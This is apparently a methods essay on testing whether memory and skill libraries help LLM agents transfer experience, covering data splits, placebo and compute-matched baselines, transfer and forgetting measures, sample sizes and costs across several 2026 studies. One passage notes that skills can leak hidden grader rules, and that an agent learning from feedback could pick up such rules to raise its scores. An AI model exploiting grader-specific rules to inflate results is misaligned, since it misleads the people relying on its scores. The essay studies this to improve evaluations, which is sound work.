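Suppose an agent has learned to process refunds at one web shop. Holding out templates ensures that no test task is an old refund request with a new customer's name. Holding out a task family tests whether experience with refunds helps with exchanges, and holding out an environment tests whether it helps at another shop. Splitting by date puts every test task after every source task, which keeps later solutions out of the memory.

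*Delivered, Not Used* (2026) gives an agent 500 software repair tasks from 12 code repositories, ordered within each repository by when developers proposed the original fixes. Before the runs, the researchers identified 66 pairs of related tasks from different repositories, and they were able to put the potentially helpful task first in 55 of them. They also tried to place tasks before lookalikes, which are superficially similar tasks that the earlier ones should not help with. Such predictions make a test more informative because, if memory helps on the related tasks but not on the lookalikes, a general effect such as a longer prompt can't easily explain the gain.

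Results should show the gain at each distance between the new tasks and the earlier ones. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) tested memories for agents that serve several users. When each pair of user and agent had its own memory, success rose by 12.3 percentage points on tasks that the same pair had attempted before, but fell by 5.6 points on tasks that nobody had attempted. The loss could be due to chance, since there were only 52 attempts at unseen tasks. Still, an average over all tasks would have hidden the difference.

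Researchers should also publish the list of tasks in each split. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether customer service experience at a shop helps an agent do the same work at an airline. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 32% to 38%, a gain of three tasks out of 50. However, the paper's table of training data lists the airline tasks instead of the shop tasks. This is probably a labeling mistake, because the table gives 115 test tasks, the size of the benchmark's shop set. A published task list would show which tasks the agent trained on.

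Hidden grading rules can inflate a gain even when the split is clean. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) compared the prompts, skills and graders in SkillsBench. In three tasks, the skill supplied a rule that the grader enforced but the prompt left out. In one of them, the agent had to measure a distance to an earthquake, and the grader accepted only answers within 0.01 km of a value calculated with a particular map projection, which only the skill named. Zhang and Long tried three ways of measuring the distance. All three identified the same earthquake, but only one passed.

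The flood task is another of the three, and its prompt doesn't define a flood. Together, the three tasks account for 17% of the total gain from skills. Without them, the average gain falls from 17.6 to 15.3 points. The skills also contain legitimate advice, so the hidden rules may explain only part of that difference. An agent that learns from feedback could also learn such rules, which would raise its score on any task with the same grader.

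### What each comparison rules out

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns against mistaking the effects of a longer context, extra computation or an isolated success for learning. Four comparisons distinguish most of these effects from learning.

| Comparison | What the agent gets | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Empty memory | The same model, harness, tools and tasks | The agent could already do the tasks |
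| Equal computation | No memory, but as many tokens as the memory system uses | More attempts or longer reasoning caused the gain |
| Raw trajectories | Similar past records, with no notes or skills | Seeing past examples is enough, and writing skills adds nothing |
| Placebo memory | Equally long notes from unrelated tasks | Any extra text or instruction to consult notes would help |

An agent tested with an empty memory must not get skills from elsewhere, such as its harness. OpenHands, a harness for coding agents, has built-in skills, and Zhang and Long report that the agent saw a list of 48 of them in four of the six supposedly skill-free runs whose prompts were available. Researchers should also reset the memory before each test task, as in Continual-ARC.

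The compute-matched agent should get as many tokens as the memory system uses to read its notes, plus a share of the tokens it uses to write them. The agent could use these for several attempts and a vote, or for one longer attempt. The researchers should choose between these options on practice tasks, because the memory system looks better if the other agent uses its tokens badly. This comparison is essential because LEGO-Prover and TroVE lost most of their advantage when budgets were equal.

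Raw trajectories are often a strong baseline for skills written from them. LifeMem groups past trajectories by workflow and writes a skill for each group. Across nine test sets, GPT-4o-mini averaged 28.8 without memory, 37.6 with skills, 42.8 with trajectories and 44.1 with both. Trajectories alone raised the average by 14.0 points, and adding skills raised it by another 1.3. The trajectories came from existing datasets and from GPT-4.1, so GPT-4o-mini was not learning from its own work.

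He and colleagues found a similar result for questions about long conversations. With Qwen3.6-27B, retrieving the original text gave 81.4% accuracy on one benchmark, higher than any of the eleven memory systems tested. Those questions mostly test recall of facts, which favours retrieving the original text.

Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a placebo test in *SkillCenter*. They built a library of 216,938 skills from papers, websites and public collections. Four models attempted programming and data tasks with no skills, with three skills retrieved from the library, or with a placebo of three irrelevant skills of similar length. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 87% of 1,979 tasks without skills, 83% with retrieved skills and 84% with the placebo. Since the placebo lowered the score by 3 points, most of the 4-point loss with retrieved skills probably came from having three extra documents in the prompt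 rather than from bad advice.

The models in this test gave a single reply instead of working in steps, and none of the skills came from their own experience. A placebo for an agent's own memory should come from the same model and use the same format, but describe unrelated tasks. The real memory has to beat both the placebo and an empty memory, because if irrelevant notes distract the agent, relevant notes could beat them and still be worse than no notes.

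When a memory brings no gain, another comparison can help show whether the skills were unhelpful or the agent failed to find them. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) runs each task without skills, with skills that a person has picked for it, and with a library from which the agent must choose. Comparing the first two conditions shows how much good skills could help, and comparing the last two shows how much of that help the agent loses by having to find the skills itself. Sha and colleagues found a total loss on 18 questions about details in research papers. Four models got 61% to 78% right when given the relevant skill, but none right when the harness had to search for it, although it was in the library.

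A claim of transfer should name the memory system and the model, because results from one model may not apply to another. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the memory system Mem0 nearly doubled GPT-5.5's average progress on a set of tasks, from 0.178 to 0.343 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the memory systems in the study reliably helped Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Forward transfer, backward transfer and forgetting

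Suppose an agent learns $N$ task families one after another. After each family, the researchers freeze a copy of the agent's memory and test the agent with that copy on new tasks from every family. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the score on family $j$ after learning the first $i$ families, and $R_{0,j}$ the score with an empty memory.

Forward transfer is the change on a family before the agent has any experience with it:

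$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}\left(R_{j-1,j} - R_{0,j}\right).$$

Backward transfer is the effect of later experience on families the agent has already learned:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\left(R_{N,j} - R_{j,j}\right).$$

Forgetting is the fall from the best score the agent has reached since learning a family:

$$\text{Forgetting} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\left(\max_{j \leq i \leq N} R_{i,j} - R_{N,j}\right).$$

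Here is an invented example with three families of customer service tasks.

| Latest family in memory | Refunds | Exchanges | Bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Refunds | 70% | 60% | 58% |
| Exchanges | 76% | 80% | 64% |
| Bookings | 64% | 74% | 82% |

Experience with refunds raised the agent's score on exchanges by 10 points before it learned exchanges. Earlier experience raised its score on bookings by 4 points before it learned bookings, so forward transfer averages 7 points. The agent's final scores on refunds and exchanges were each 6 points lower than just after it learned them, so backward transfer is −6 points. Forgetting is measured from the peak score, which for refunds was a 76% reached after the agent first learned them. The agent therefore forgot 12 points on refunds and 6 on exchanges, an average of 9.

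The final scores average 73.3%, 23.3 points above the average with an empty memory. Most of that gain comes from practice on the same task families, so a paper that called the 23.3 points transfer would be misleading even though the number is accurate.

Papers can use the same name for different measures. Qiu and colleagues divide each backward change by the earlier score, which gives −8.0% in the example instead of −6 points. By this measure, later experience raised GPT-4o-mini's scores on earlier tasks by 5.7% with LifeMem and lowered them by 7.0% with Synapse, which retrieves trajectories. Dividing gives low scores a lot of weight, since a rise from 2% to 4% counts as +100%.

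Yang and colleagues count only rises in score as backward transfer and only falls as forgetting, so chance alone makes both measures positive. If an agent with no memory solves a task half the time, its second attempt will be better than its first a quarter of the time and worse a quarter of the time. Comparing single attempts would then show 25 points each of backward transfer and forgetting. Averaging several attempts before comparing scores reduces this effect, and giving the agent without memory the same repeated tests would show how much of it remains.

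Subtracting their forgetting score from their backward transfer score gives the net change, which doesn't have this bias. For example, the memory system HippoRAG-v2 had 7.0 points of forward transfer in coding streams that mostly contained harmful tasks. It also had 6.0 points of backward transfer and 16.2 of forgetting, for a net loss of 10.2. These numbers imply that the helpful tasks at the start raised its score by about 17 points and the later tasks lowered it by about 10.

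### What one average hides

*Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SeqMem-Eval to measure these effects separately. It scores the agent while the agent works through a stream of tasks, then tests the memory on held-out tasks. It also measures backward transfer and forgetting after different delays, along with token use and running time. The table shows results on ALFWorld's household tasks with Qwen3-8B.

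| Memory | Success during the stream | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 75.0% |
| ExpeL, several attempts per task | 79.3% | 62.5% |
| ExpeL, one attempt per task | 59.3% | 58.3% |
| G-Memory | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 51.4% | 58.3% |

Three of the four memories seemed to help during the stream, but on held-out tasks all four scored below the agent without memory. ExpeL's gain during the stream seems to come mostly from retries, because it fell from 26.4 to 6.4 points when the agent had only one attempt per task.

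The held-out scores are consistent with a set of 24 tasks, so the first version of ExpeL may have lost only three tasks, which could be chance. But that version also improved more during the stream than on held-out problems in two other subjects. On competition maths, it gained 11.6 points during the stream and none on held-out problems. On engineering questions, it gained 16.9 points during the stream and 4.2 on held-out problems.

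Improvement over time doesn't establish transfer either. On ALFWorld, ExpeL's score on held-out tasks, with several attempts allowed, rose as its memory grew. A fitted line climbed 22 points over the task stream, but the final score was still lower than the score with an empty memory. A chart that started after the first few notes would leave out the empty-memory score and could make this look like successful learning.

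SeqMem-Eval also retests the agent on a task immediately after storing experience from it. The gain was often under 5 points and sometimes negative. This is a quick early check, since a note that doesn't help with the task it came from is unlikely to help with another.

One of the measures Dong and colleagues use needs more caution. They record how far the running success rate falls from its peak, and treat a large fall as a sign of unstable memory. Agent Workflow Memory fell 48.6 points on ALFWorld to finish at 51.4%, so its peak was 100%. An agent can reach that peak by solving just the first task. The rate would also fall without any memory if the harder tasks came later, so the chart should also show the running success rate of the agent without memory.

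### Harm, use and cost

A test can find harm only if it includes tasks the agent can already do. Zhang and Long divided the SkillsBench results into 1,531 combinations of task, model and harness. In 60%, the agent never succeeded without skills, so skills couldn't make it do worse. Tang and colleagues deliberately include tasks the agent has solved before and tasks that only look like the ones a note is for.

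A simple count of harmed tasks is unreliable. Of the 83 tasks that Zhang and Long could test, 13 had lower average scores with skills, but none of these losses was statistically significant. Thirty tasks had significant gains. With three runs per condition in each of 18 configurations, a skill has to lower success on a task by roughly 24 points before a test is likely to detect the loss. Correcting for the number of tasks tested raises this threshold to between 28 and 39 points. With ten runs per condition, the uncorrected threshold would fall from 24 points to about 13.

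Some of the harm is real, though. Zhang and Long set aside one run per condition, used the others to pick out combinations in which skills seemed to hurt, and then measured the loss in the runs they had set aside. The apparent loss averaged 55.6 points in the runs used for selection and 6.9 points (95% interval 0.7 to 12.9) in the runs set aside. Researchers should likewise identify harmed tasks with some of their runs and measure the harm with others.

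The same problem affects rules for deciding when to use a memory. One rule is to load skills only if the agent scores below 80% without them. This seemed to add 2.7 points on past results, but it added nothing on runs that Zhang and Long had set aside. The rule also seemed to add 3.5 points when they randomly swapped the labels "with skills" and "without skills", which removes any real effect.

Suppose an agent solves a task 70% of the time with or without a skill. It will pass three runs in a row without the skill 34% of the time. In those cases, the rule skips the skill and sets the agent's score to 100%, which creates an apparent gain of about 10 points on average.

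Researchers should also record which notes the harness retrieves, whether the agent opens them, and whether the notes change what it does. Wu and colleagues found that agents often keep a rule while discarding the script it came from, so searching for copied text can miss a note's influence. A more direct check is to remove the retrieved note and run the task again several times.

Token use can change which memory method is worth using. In SeqMem-Eval, simple retrieval of past examples used more than four times as many tokens as no memory. ExpeL with several attempts used 7.4 times as many, G-Memory about 13 times, and a version of Dynamic Cheatsheet about 36 times, but that version performed about as well as methods that used far fewer tokens.

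### How many tasks and streams?

Suppose an agent solves 55% of tasks with an empty memory and 58% with a full one. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the usual 5% significance level. If the two agents attempt different tasks, each needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1-p_0)^2} \approx 4{,}300,$$

where $p_0$ is 0.55 and $p_1$ is 0.58.

Giving both agents the same tasks is more efficient. Let $\delta$ be the gain and $d$ the share of tasks whose outcome differs between the two agents. Then

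$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

If outcomes with and without the memory differ on 20% of tasks, a 3-point gain means that the agent succeeds only with the memory on 11.5% of tasks and only without it on 8.5%. Detecting that gain takes about 1,740 tasks, though larger gains take far fewer.

| True gain over 55% | Different tasks, per agent | Same tasks, 20% of outcomes differ |
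|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4,300 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 1,530 | 630 |
| 10 points | 370 | 150 |

The 20% figure is realistic. Ye and colleagues ran an agent without memory on WebArena three times, and it succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 22.1% of tasks. This implies that any two runs disagree on about 15% of tasks. Repeated runs average out much of this noise. If the agent with memory is equally inconsistent, running each agent three times would reduce the number of tasks needed from 1,740 to about 880, close to the 812 in WebArena.

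These figures assume the tasks are independent, but tasks from the same template tend to improve or get worse together. If the correlation between them were 0.3, WebArena's 812 tasks from 241 templates would provide about as much information as 475 independent ones. The analysis should therefore treat the tasks from each template as a group.

Test tasks also share a memory, so thousands of them can show precisely whether that memory helps, but not whether the method would produce another helpful one. In a test of the method, each complete stream counts as one observation. If the spread between ReasoningBank's runs on WebArena's GitLab tasks is typical, detecting an average gain of 3 points would take about 15 pairs of streams.

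The task streams should use different orders, because order alone can change scores by more than the effect under study. With GPT-4o-mini, LifeMem scored 44.1 when similar tasks were grouped together and 39.6 when tasks came in random order.

### Cost and repeated work

Running all these comparisons would cost a modest amount on some benchmarks. One pass through WebArena with GPT-5-mini costs about \$25, so 15 passes with each of five set-ups (the memory and its four comparisons) would cost about \$1,900. Building the memories and giving the comparisons the same amount of computation would add to that. Long tasks with the most expensive models could cost many times more.

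A group with less money can start by comparing one frozen memory with an empty memory and a placebo, and continue only if the frozen memory shows a gain. It can also save money by tracking one repeated task, as PATH-Bench does, instead of retesting every task family at every stage.

Another valid objection is that working agents often meet the same tasks again, so a test on unfamiliar tasks understates how useful their memory is. The solution is to measure the gain on both repeated and unfamiliar tasks and weight each by how often such tasks come up. With the 12.3-point gain on repeated tasks and the 5.6-point loss on unfamiliar ones from *Who Remembers What?*, the memory would help overall if more than about 31% of tasks were repeats. A company can estimate that share from its own records.

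### How existing designs compare

The table compares five published designs with this protocol. All five include an agent without memory.

| Design | Test tasks | Memory during the test | Other comparisons | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Later tasks in the same benchmark | Keeps changing | Past trajectories, in some tests | Three runs in each of up to three orders |
| Yang and colleagues | One repeated task, with experience only from others | Never stores the repeated task | Retrieved trajectories | 50 streams of each kind, five runs each |
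| Dong and colleagues | Held-out tasks from the same and other benchmarks | Frozen | Retrieved past examples | Main results give no error ranges |
| Qiu and colleagues | Held-out tasks, plus two unfamiliar sets | Complete before the test | Retrieved trajectories | Grouped and random orders |
| Lenton and colleagues | Fresh versions of old puzzles, and unfamiliar puzzles | Frozen | Stored demonstrations | Error ranges across tasks |

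Yang and colleagues have by far the most repetition, but their source and test tasks come from the same benchmark. Lenton and colleagues separate old from unfamiliar tasks most clearly, though only with artificial puzzles. No study in the table includes a placebo memory or a compute-matched baseline. Sha and colleagues have shown how to run a placebo, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues have shown how to match computation, so one of these designs could include both without a new method.
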